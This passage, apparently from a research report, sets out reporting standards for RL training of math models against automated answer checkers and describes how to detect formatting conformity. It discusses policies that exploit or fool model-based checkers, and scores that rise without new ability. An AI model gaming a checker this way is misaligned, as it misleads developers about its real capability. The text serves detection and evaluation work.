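| Checker errors | False-negative and false-positive rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, whether errors are random or systematic, and the share of invalid responses | Error rates and answer forms change during training |
| Resistance to exploits | Results of deliberate attempts to fool any model-based checker | Accuracy on ordinary responses does not predict exploitation |
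| Training | Oracle reward, final and best checkpoints, variation between runs, and success with one and with several attempts | The best checkpoint of a single run can hide a later collapse |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, random and format-only rewards for comparison, recent benchmarks, and results by type of problem | A score can rise without any new mathematical ability |
| Data | Audited references, with the checker's verdicts and the code | Others can then find errors that the developers missed |

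To detect formatting conformity, a report would also need to state how often correct answers use each form at successive checkpoints, including forms the training checker rejects. If a rejected form disappears while oracle accuracy stays level with that of a run that used a more accurate checker, the policy has probably changed only its notation. If oracle accuracy falls below that run's, the developer can compare the two runs on problems where the checker made few errors, to see whether the policy lost ability there too or only missed practice on the badly graded problems.
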